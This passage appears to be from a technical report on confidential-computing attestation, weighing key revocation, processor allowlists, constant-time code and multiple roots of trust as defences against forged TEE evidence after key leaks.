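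Revocation works only if somebody notices that a key has leaked, which is difficult when forged evidence looks exactly like real evidence. After a revocation, M can buy another server and extract its key. Revoking a key in June also doesn't establish which records from March are genuine, unless an independent log recorded them before the leak. With DDRop, a machine can produce false evidence while its key is still secret, so the manufacturer would have to revoke a key that nobody has stolen.

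B could also accept evidence only from a list of approved processors. It would then reject evidence from M's own server, no matter how well M had forged the measurement. Intel notes that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the platforms' certificates. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists, or checks that a machine is in a secure data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes this kind of assurance for confidential virtual machines. A company that accepts requests from unfamiliar agents would have to rely on somebody else's list, and an insider could still attack an approved machine.

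Constant-time code performs the same steps and visits the same memory locations whatever the secret is, which defeats most timing and page-fault attacks. Intel and AMD both recommend established practices of this kind (*TDXRay*, 2026). Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the prompt. It handled the full 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3.2 and added little time compared with the time the model needs to answer. But constant-time code doesn't stop repeated values from producing repeated ciphertexts. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys on AMD hardware from OpenSSL code that was already constant-time.

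B can also require evidence from more than one root of trust, so that a single stolen key is not enough. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, in addition to the chip maker's endorsement. M would then need both an Intel key and an endorsement from A's company. This excludes outsiders who own a server, but it doesn't protect B from A's company.

Two roots of trust help only if they attest to the same machine. In the TEE.fail experiments, the NVIDIA evidence was genuine but came from a different computer, and the forged Intel evidence hid the mismatch. Each piece of evidence has to identify the machine that produced the other, and the party that confirms this link must not depend on the leaked key.
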